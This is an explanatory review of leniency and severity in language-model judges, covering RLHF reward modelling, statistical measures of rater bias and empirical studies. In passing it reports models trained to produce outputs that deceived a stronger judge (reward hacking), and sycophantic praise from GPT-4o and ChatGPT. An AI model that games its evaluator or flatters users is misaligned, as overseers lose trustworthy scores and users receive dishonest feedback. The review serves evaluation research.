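# Score inflation in language models trained with human feedback, and the part played by reward-model preferences

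## Ratings by language models and the question of where leniency comes from

Language models now rate school essays, translations, computer code, and the answers of other language models. A model used this way is called a judge. A judge is lenient, or inflates its scores, when its ratings are systematically higher than those from human raters or verified answer keys for the same items. Several studies have found leniency, and one possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that helped turn text predictors into assistants. On this account, people like high marks and kind words, a model of their preferences learns to favor both, and the assistant learns to give them.

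Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that language models can give undeserved high marks to writing. He started from three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He rewrote them many times, adding bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the results out of 10 for literary quality. The models consistently rated near-nonsense higher, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report. One highly rated version included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The effect persisted with the models' reasoning features switched on.

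Heilig's work had not yet been peer reviewed when AFP reported it. It also does not show that language model judges are lenient in general, since a judge that favors ornate prose may rate plain prose strictly. Human raters can also be too lenient or too severe, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) cites research on this going back to 1980. The human ratings against which researchers compare a judge can therefore be inaccurate too.

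The harm a generous rating does depends on how it is used. If the purpose is to rank models, a judge that adds the same amount to every score does no harm. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions, a task on which human markers agree almost perfectly. One small judge, Mistral 7B, agreed with the human marks only moderately, yet it put the nine models in nearly the same order as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.98). Another small judge, Gemma 2B, scored some models above the human marks and others far below them, so subtracting a constant from its scores would not correct them.

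Even a constant surplus matters when the score itself is used, for example to decide whether a student's essay passes a fixed mark. If a company uses a lenient judge to count how many of its chatbot's answers contain errors, the judge will miss some. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts on 302 responses, using a rubric that mostly listed faults to look for. Four of the judges were lenient and so underestimated the error rate. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored the responses about one percentage point lower than the experts did.

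Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to score responses from 0 to 9 and then used those scores as rewards to train other models. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and credits each one according to how far its score lies above or below the group's average. Scoring the whole group one point too high therefore changes nothing, but scoring one kind of response too high trains the model to produce that kind. Models trained under judges without a reasoning step received rising scores from their own judge while their scores from a stronger judge began to fall. Models trained under reasoning judges did very well with the stronger judge too, but they did so by learning to produce outputs that deceived it.

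A common remedy for a biased judge is to average the ratings of several judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that averaging corrects for differences between judges but not for any bias they share. If leniency comes from a training recipe that most developers follow, a panel of models from different companies will still be lenient.

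### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text, but its training objective does not require it to follow instructions or assess anything fairly. The later training steps took their familiar form in InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

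They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses. They then trained the models further on these examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the models' outputs from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into comparisons of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

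A reward model turns the comparisons into a number. Developers usually start from the SFT model and, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, fit it with an output layer that gives a single value r for a prompt x and a response. The link between values and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) states in this form:

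P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The training loss for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice the person really made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores the preferred response two points below. In the second case, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the gap.

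This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding five points to every reward changes nothing, and a reward model cannot be "too generous" in the way a judge can. The data record which response a person chose but not why. If people tend to pick the response with more praise in it, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding praise, whether or not the praise is accurate. In the rest of this discussion, a "reward-model preference" is a feature that raises the reward while quality stays the same.

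The last step trains the language model itself, called the policy in this context, which is a probability distribution over responses. For InstructGPT, the team used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Without a constraint, this process can produce strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used it. In practice, the penalty on a response is a coefficient β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the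 policy and its probability under the starting model. A response that has become ten times as likely is penalized by about 2.3β, and needs that much extra reward to make up for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy out of regions where the reward model is unreliable. Liu and colleagues, however, trained without it by default because they saw no gain in performance. The penalty's effect on ratings is discussed later, with the mechanism of training.

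Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy under the KL penalty has a known formula, which can be solved for the reward. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the best policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives DPO by substituting this expression into the loss for the comparisons. The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training then pushes the probability ratio higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. DPO therefore leaves no separate reward model to inspect for a preference for high scores, and the policy learns any such preference directly from the comparisons.

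### RLHF as one ingredient

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes how a field that began with the core methods of RLHF has grown into a broader set of post-training techniques. With AI feedback, a language model compares or scores outputs in place of the contractors. With verifiable rewards, the developer checks the output directly, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. According to Liu and colleagues, verifiable rewards have worked well for reasoning tasks, while human or AI feedback still predominates where nobody can check quality directly.

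Whether reinforcement learning pushes ratings upwards depends on what it rewards. When Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges, the reward fell with the square of the distance between the judge's score and a stronger model's score. A judge that gave 8 where the stronger model gave 5 therefore lost as much reward as one that gave 2.

Commercial models are usually trained on a mixture of rewards. OpenAI mentions "reward signals from a variety of sources" in a description of its process quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. The mixture can go wrong even when each part looks sensible. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained of flattery. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward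 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". So one part of the human feedback may have encouraged flattery while the main reward discouraged it, a distinction that is lost if the flattery is blamed on "RLHF" as a whole.

### Whose work is the model rating?

A model may rate a third party's work, work that appears to be the user's, or its own answer. Score inflation has different likely causes in each case, and finding it in one is weak evidence that it occurs in the others.

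In the trivia experiment, where the judges graded answers from third parties, Thakur and colleagues found that most judges leaned towards "correct" when in doubt. Asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, an exam-taking model might answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which the human guidelines counted as under-specified and therefore wrong. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 34% of such answers and Llama-3 70B 23%, although both caught more than 96% of answers that named a wrong person. Some judges, especially Llama-2 70B, also accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to many questions. Kindness doesn't obviously explain either error, since there was no author in the conversation to please. The researchers suspect that a judge given an irrelevant answer may end up assessing the reference answer instead.

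A language model may rate work more leniently when it seems to be the user's own. Feedback that shifts with what the user seems to want is called feedback sycophancy. In April 2026 a writer sent ChatGPT a link to 37 seconds of joke sound effects and presented them as their own track. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT will praise the mood and 'bedroom/DIY texture' of fart sounds* reports that it gave the track 7/10 for the idea, 5.5 to 6 for execution and 8/10 for potential. A year earlier, around the time of the GPT-4o update, a reporter for Fortune (2025) asked for feedback on ideas for an outline and got back words like "amazing" and "a game-changer". These anecdotes have no control, since nobody gave ChatGPT the same sound effects as a stranger's work. ChatGPT also described passages beyond the end of the track, so its marks may have had little to do with the sound.

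A model rates its own work when it states its confidence in an answer it has just given or scores text it wrote earlier. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), human raters and a language model scored feedback written by teaching assistants and by that same model. The model rated its own feedback higher than the humans did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. An average over both sets would have made the model look more accurate than it was on either. The pattern may reflect a bias towards its own work, as the study suggests, or just a preference for the style it writes in.

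### Four links

The claim that RLHF causes leniency is really a chain of four claims:

1. Human comparisons favour high or kind ratings. Given two responses that assess a piece of work, people tend to choose the one with the higher mark or the warmer words, even where the stricter one is nearer the truth.
2. The reward model learns this tendency, so that a higher number or more praise raises the reward while quality stays the same.
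3. Training against that reward moves the policy towards such responses.
4. The shift carries over to prompts that ask for a judgment, including those where a program reads the score and no user is waiting to hear it.

Any of these can be false while the others hold. People who compare assessments may well reward useful criticism, though this probably depends on whose work is being assessed. InstructGPT's contractors compared responses to prompts that mostly came from other people, so the responses seldom praised the contractors' own work. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, may click thumbs-up on a review of their own short story, and one would expect such ratings to favour kindness more strongly.

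Even if people do favour high marks, the reward model may get too few examples to learn that preference. Grading has no category of its own among InstructGPT's comparison prompts, of which 45.6% asked for generated text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. It could fall under classification (3.5%) or "other" (3.5%), or occur within a chat. There were far more examples from which to learn a general preference for a warm tone than a preference for an 8 over a 6. A reward model with either preference may still change the policy little if the KL penalty is strong or another part of the reward opposes the preference, as OpenAI's primary signal apparently did.

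The carry-over to judging is perhaps the least secure of the four. A habit learned mostly on requests for text and conversation would have to change a bare number in an evaluation script. Habits from this training can spread, since Ouyang and colleagues observed that InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and about code, both very rare in its fine-tuning data. But a spread to judging is not guaranteed, and some evidence goes against it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models tended to give essays lower marks than human raters did.

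A language model's leniency as a judge does not show that reward-model preferences caused it. All the language models that Thakur and colleagues used as judges were already instruction-tuned, so their tendency to mark answers "correct" could come from pretraining, SFT or preference training. Telling these apart requires having the same model rate the same items before and after each stage.

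## Measuring leniency and correcting for it

To find out whether a training stage made a model more lenient, researchers need a measure of leniency. Correlation and percent agreement, the statistics they usually report when comparing a judge with people, don't measure it.

### Offset and slope

For ratings on a numerical scale, a straight line captures most of what matters. If q is the human score for an item and s is the judge's score, then

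s = a + bq + error

The slope b is how much the judge's rating rises when the human rating rises by one point. The offset is the average of s − q over all items. It equals a only when the slope is exactly 1. Suppose that human raters give four essays 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and that two judges rate the same essays:

| Human score | Judge A | A minus human | Judge B | B minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
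| 2 | 4 | +2 | 6 | +4 |
| 4 | 6 | +2 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 7 | +1 |
| 8 | 10 | +2 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Average: 5 | 7 | +2 | 6.75 | +1.75 |

Judge A follows the line s = 2 + q, and judge B follows s = 5.5 + 0.25q, where s is the judge's score and q is the human score. Their average offsets are nearly the same, but A is two points too generous to every essay, while B is four points too generous to the worst essay and slightly harsh on the best. B scores essays too high when people rate them below about 7.3 and too low when people rate them above that. If a researcher tested B on essays that people score at 8 on average, its offset would be −0.5 and the researcher would call it severe. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same model is lenient simply because one of them used better essays.

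Both judges' scores correlate perfectly with the human scores, because adding a constant to the ratings or stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the correlation. Exact agreement is zero for both, but it would also be zero for a judge two points too severe, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. Pass/fail agreement at a pass mark of 5 doesn't show it either. Judge A wrongly passes one essay in four and the severe judge wrongly fails one in four, so each agrees with the human verdict 75% of the time.

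*LLM Judges as Raters* compares twelve models' scores with human scores on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which were marked from 0 to 1000. The models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6), and eleven of the twelve averaged below the human scores. Someone who chose a judge by its correlation would not have seen this 219-point spread.

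A known offset is easy to subtract. In the same study, an offset correction based on just 10 human-scored essays reduced the judges' typical error (root mean square) from 191 points to 167, and one based on 100 essays reduced it to 160. Fitting a line instead of a constant brought it to 154. The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, which neither correction can remove. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed according to the human scores but failed according to Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges. The offset correction reduced that share to 10%, but a further 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed.

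A slope far below 1 is harder to correct. Recovering the human score from judge B's rating requires subtracting 5.5 and multiplying by four, which also multiplies any random error in the rating by four.

### Noise in the human scores

The ENEM judges looked much like judge B. On average they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. However, unreliable human scores can produce the same pattern by themselves. An essay lands in the bottom fifth partly because it is weak and partly because its human rater happened to mark it too low, so even a perfectly accurate judge will score such essays above their human marks. The reverse happens at the top. This effect, regression to the mean, pulls the slope b in the equation towards zero. If 30% of the variance in the human scores is noise, a judge that tracks true quality one for one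 will have an estimated slope of 0.7.

A second human rating solves the problem, so *LLM Judges as Raters* turned to ASAP, a collection of English school essays that two trained raters scored independently. The study sorted essays by the first rater's score and measured the judges against the second rater, whose errors were unrelated to the sorting. All eleven judges tested still squeezed the scale on two of the four essay sets. The third set showed no squeezing, and on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the judges were relatively more generous to the better essays. Judges therefore do flatter weak work on some tasks, but any study that finds this tendency using a single set of human ratings has probably overstated it.

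### Accept or reject

Many judges give only a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, and two rates describe their errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid items that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid items that it rejects. A lenient judge typically has a high TPR and a low TNR.

Thakur and colleagues derived a leniency parameter from these rates. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability Pc, and otherwise flips a weighted coin that lands on "correct" with probability P+, whether or not the answer is right. This means that

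TPR = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

TNR = Pc + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

Adding the two equations gives TPR + TNR = 1 + Pc. Subtracting the second from 1 gives 1 − TNR = (1 − Pc) × P+. Solving for the two unknowns:

Pc = TPR + TNR − 1

P+ = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

The numerator of the last fraction is the rate at which the judge accepts bad answers, and the denominator is that rate plus the rate at which it rejects good ones. A P+ above 0.5 therefore means that the judge is more prone to accept bad answers than to reject good ones. P+ does not measure how often the judge errs overall, so it needs to be read together with Pc. For example, a judge with a TPR of 99% and a TNR of 97% is nearly perfect but has a P+ of 0.75.

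If a share v of the answers is valid, the judge accepts a share of Pc × v + (1 − Pc) × P+. Pc is therefore the slope of the straight line above, which crosses the true value where v equals P+. The judge overstates the accuracy of any model below that point and understates it above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same crossing point without using a coin. In its example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% inflates scores below 75% and deflates those above.

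The estimates from the trivia experiment are below. The last column is the average score each judge gave the nine exam-taking models, minus the human average of 69.75%.

| Judge | Pc | P+ | Offset (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.38 | 0.87 | +2.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.63 | 0.75 | +15.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.63 | 0.74 | +13.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | +9.7 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | +4.8 |
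| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | +10.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | +4.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | +1.4 |

Ten of the eleven judges have a P+ well above 0.5. The judges are models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures describe an older generation. A judge can have a high P+ without inflating scores, as GPT-4 Turbo did. It was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, but about 70% of the answers were right, so the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

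JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to judge, appears to be the only strict one. I would not rely on this result, because the model's P+ of 0.19 is hard to reconcile with its scores.

With those two values, the formula predicts an average score of about 54%, but JudgeLM's actual average was 74.5%, higher than the human average. The published 0.19 may be an error.

Treating the judges' mistakes as coin flips is also a strong assumption. Their mistakes were not random, since they missed most under-specified answers but caught nearly all wrong names. The two formulas only restate the TPR and TNR, so those rates cannot be used to test the assumption. Thakur and colleagues found that Pc correlates with Scott's π, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, at 0.98, but this does not test P+. They also found that judges who agreed with the human marker on more than 90% of answers could still give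 a model a score more than 10 points off.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured the two error rates on a harder task. Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then judged every piece of feedback, from all 14 models, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the labelling took about 200 hours for five of them.

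Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness bias, though a judge with no tendency to agree would produce the same rates if it could not spot the mistakes in the feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback (a TNR of 53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (a TPR of 83.8%).

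Percent agreement hides leniency almost completely here, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback (TPR) and rejects 25% of invalid feedback (TNR) agrees with the experts on about 91% of items, slightly less than the 92.5% that a program accepting everything would reach.

The researchers tried to correct for the judges' leniency by combining their votes. They scored each method by its largest error in estimating the share of a model's feedback that was valid, across the six models with human labels. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points and a simple majority vote by 14.8. Much of the majority vote's error came from judges that failed to return a verdict in the right format, and repairing these cases cut it to 4.8 points. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, was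 off by only 2.8 points, but it caught just 30.9% of the invalid feedback. No voting rule can recover the items that all 14 judges missed, which made up more than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

Their other method estimates the error rates directly. Each of the 14 judges assesses each of the 14 models, which gives 196 observed acceptance rates. Each observed rate should equal

g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

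where g is the share of that model's feedback that is valid. The method searches for the 42 unknowns (14 values of g, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs) that best fit the observed rates, and human labels for some models hold the solution in place. Without any human labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model brought it level with the best vote, and labels for five models cut it to 1.2 points.

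The "maximum" error is an average over six tests of one model each, because each test used five of the six labelled models for fitting and left only one for testing. The six models were also similar, and for five of them between 92.8% and 95.4% of the feedback was valid. Guessing that each model's share equalled the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression beats that guess, but the test doesn't show how well it would work on a model whose feedback is often wrong.

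### Correcting for known error rates

If the TPR and TNR are known, a single judge's score can be corrected with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (observed share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If half of the items are valid, a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% correctly accepts 48% of all items and wrongly accepts another 37.5%, for a total of 85.5%. The formula gives (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.21, or 50%, which is the true share of valid items.

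Subtracting an offset would not have worked. On a set where 92.5% of items are valid, the same judge accepts 94.4%, an offset of 1.9 points. Subtracting that from 85.5% gives 83.6%, still far from 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that when the share of valid items differs between the labelled set and the new one, corrections based on the average difference become inaccurate, while the Rogan-Gladen formula stays accurate as long as the judge's error rates remain the same.

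The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, equals Pc. It is zero when a judge accepts good and bad items equally often, so *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires a nonzero denominator for its results to hold. A small denominator is also a problem because it magnifies errors. In the example it is 0.21, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed share by nearly five. If the TNR is estimated from 100 invalid items, the uncertainty in that rate alone gives the corrected score a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way. When only 7.5% of items are invalid, finding 100 invalid ones requires labelling more than 1,300 items.

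At that point it may be better to skip the judge and use the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. None of the seven, after correction, gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, the corrected GPT-4.1 mini judge did give a more precise estimate.

The correction is much safer when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its TPR was 87.1% and its TNR was 96.8%, so the denominator was 0.84 and the correction magnified errors by a factor of only about 1.2. The correction still depends on the same rates holding for all 65,704 pairs.

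That assumption can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The shared rates were in effect Qwen's and gave the correction a denominator of 0.38. Dividing by 0.38 multiplied a gap that already pointed the wrong way by about 2.6. The shared rates did not fit Gemma, whose own denominator was 0.09, because the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide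 to show which model was more accurate.

Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points. Error rates can also change when a developer updates the judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered scores on the same essays by 133 points, so a correction fitted to the older version would have been badly wrong for the newer one.

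### Lenient and severe human raters

If the human raters are a point too severe, an accurate judge will appear a point too lenient. This hardly matters for the trivia questions, but it might for essays.

Educational researchers have long estimated how severe each rater is with a model called many-facet Rasch measurement. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, the model states that

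log(probability of the higher score / probability of the lower) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold between the two scores

Suppose one rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. A rater one unit more severe, choosing between the same two scores, gives the 4 27% of the time. When several raters score the same items, the model can separate the effect of a harsh rater from that of a weak summary.

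The model can't detect leniency that all the raters share. Adding one unit to every summary's quality and one to every rater's severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so severity only has meaning relative to other raters. A study that fits the model only to scores from language models can show which judge is the most lenient, but it needs human ratings as an anchor to show whether they are all lenient.

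*Rating the Raters* (2026) measures the severity of language models that rate hate speech, using a scale set by human annotators. It first fits a statistical model to the human ratings, then holds the resulting scores and item difficulties fixed while estimating each language model's severity. All the language models had lower severity than the median human. Low severity here means that a rater flags content more readily, and so is harsher on the people who wrote it. The sign convention also varies between papers. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a higher severity estimate means a more lenient rater. By that measure, the language model was the most lenient scorer on both tasks, an older machine-learning system was the strictest, and the human raters fell in between.

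Differences among trained human raters may be small compared with those among language models. On the ASAP essays, the two trained raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the most lenient and most severe model judges differed by 15% to 33%. Part of that gap comes from comparing eleven judges with two people, but *LLM Judges as Raters* adjusted for this and still found the spread among judges to be 8 to 15 times as large. The human scores for the ENEM essays are a weaker reference because they came from essay-correction websites that do not identify their raters. This weakens the claim that eleven judges were severe, which depends on those scores, but does not affect the 219-point spread between judges.

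Bias in the human reference scores matters less when measuring the effect of training. If the same items are scored before and after training, the human scores cancel out of the change in the model's offset, along with any errors in them. Human scores are still needed to judge whether the change brought the model closer to the truth.

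## Where model raters are lenient, accurate or severe

When researchers have language models and people score the same items, the models are lenient on some tasks, accurate on others and severe on still others.

### Payment experts, counselling raters and physicians

One clear case of leniency among recent models comes from the payments industry. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar) to explain why some kinds of merchant, from grocery stores to betting sites, are riskier than others. Each model then scored all five explanations, including its own, out of 10 for accuracy, clarity, consistency, completeness and usefulness. Twenty-six experts from a payment network scored the same explanations with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written each one.

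The models' scores averaged 0.46 points above the experts', and were higher in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and text. When rating its own text, GPT-5.1 scored 0.01 points below the experts, while Claude scored 0.20 above, Grok 1.03 above and Gemini 1.14 above. A preference for their own work explains only part of the inflation, because the published scores imply that the models averaged about 0.63 points above the experts when rating themselves and 0.42 above when rating each other.

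The main text gives no slope, but the published averages imply one of about 0.8, or 0.9 without the self-ratings. Five texts are too few to estimate a slope well, and the experts scored all of them between 7.7 and 8.9, so the study can't show how the judges treat bad work. The scores themselves are also in some doubt. Wang and colleagues describe ten independent scoring runs for each combination, but they seem to have prompted the judge to carry out the ten runs itself and report the mean, which it could do in a single reply. In the example they print, GPT-5.1's five scores for Claude's text average 9.22, but its final score is 9.02.

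Gemini 3 showed no such leniency towards counselling sessions. In *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini and two graduate students with psychology-related training rated 522 dialogues from 1 to 5 on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception. Three AI systems played the counsellor. Gemini's ratings averaged 0.022 points below one student's and 0.043 below the other's. It was harsher than average on the weakest system, TheraMind, which it rated 0.170 below the first student and 0.076 below the second. The study reports no slope across dialogues, but Gemini did not rate the systems closer together than the students did. The best and worst systems were 0.73 points apart in its ratings, compared with 0.55 and 0.72 in the students'.

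The students may also have been generous. Under the rubric, 3 is the default when there is little evidence and 5 should be used sparingly, yet all three raters gave a 4 or a 5 about 80% of the time. An offset near zero shows only that Gemini was about as generous as the students.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared nine models with ten physicians as raters of answers to 3,800 German medical exam questions. Each question had five answers written by language models, and the raters, who could see a reference answer, marked each one correct or incorrect. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. On these, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 87.8% of answers, about as often as a single physician agreed with the other nine (88.3%). Gemma 3 4B,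 a much smaller model, agreed with the majority on 69.2%.

Philipp and colleagues report agreement with the physicians but not an offset or a slope, though the agreement limits how large the offset can be. Even if all of Gemini's errors were in the same direction, it would have accepted at most 12.2 percentage points too many or too few answers. For Gemma the limit is 30.8 points, which leaves room for a lot of leniency or severity. The study therefore shows that a strong model can mark short clinical answers about as well as a physician, but not whether its remaining errors tend to be lenient or severe.

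### Essays and other work scored with a rubric

Much of the recent evidence suggests that language models grade essays more severely than people do. Eleven of the twelve models in *LLM Judges as Raters* scored Brazilian practice essays below the human average. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite two similar findings. Kundu and Barbosa (2024) found that language models gave essays lower scores than people did, and Mathew and colleagues (2026) found that models penalize small errors that human graders largely overlook.

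Rao and Callison-Burch then tested three of the cheaper 2026 models on seven sets of items that people had rated on scales with ordered levels. The table gives each model's offset in levels.

| Items | Levels | Human raters per item | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 5 | 2 trained raters | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 |
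| Single chatbot turns (FED-Turn) | 3 | 5 crowd workers | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 3 | 5 crowd workers | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| AI assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 5 | published ratings | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Answers to everyday questions (LFQA) | 3–4 | 3 crowd workers | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Chat replies based on facts (Topical-Chat) | 3 | 3 researchers | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 |
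| Chat replies in a persona (PersonaChat) | 3 | 3 researchers | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.33 |

Eighteen of the 21 offsets are clearly negative. The models remained severe on six of the seven sets when they reasoned for longer or read the whole rubric at once, and so did the more expensive models from the same companies.

The offsets are largest on the 258 learners' essays, which the judges rated on six traits such as grammar and cohesion. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the lowest level in 376 of 1,548 ratings, while the human raters gave it in 11 of 3,096. Part of the offset arises because Rao and Callison-Burch rounded halves up when they averaged the two human ratings. The offsets shrink to −1.04 for Luna, −0.54 for Gemini and −0.93 for DeepSeek when measured against the unrounded averages.

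The study does report slopes for these essays, and they are low, between 0.29 and 0.44. The judges were therefore most severe on the best essays. Gemini's offset was −0.59 on the essays with the lowest overall human scores and −1.09 on those with the highest. Even so, adding one level to all of Gemini's ratings raises the share that match the human rating exactly from 29.8% to 59.6%. The two human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. Much of Gemini's error was thus severity, not an inability to tell good essays from bad ones.

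The surplus in the merchant study is about 5% of the range of possible scores, while the shortfall on the learners' essays is between 13% and 26% of the range on their scale, even when measured against the unrounded ratings.

### What might separate lenient from severe cases

The same model can be lenient on one task and severe on another, so any explanation of its errors has to involve the task as well as the model. Luna and DeepSeek rated the fact-based chat replies slightly too high and the learners' essays far too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its own merchant text 0.20 points too high but, judging by the figures in *LLM Judges as Raters*, scored the Brazilian essays about 56 points out of 1000 too low.

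Differences in item quality don't explain the pattern here. Judges with slopes below 1 should be more lenient in a study with weaker items. But the judges overrated the merchant texts, which were good by the experts' standards, and Gemini 3.8 Flash underrated even the weakest group of learners' essays.

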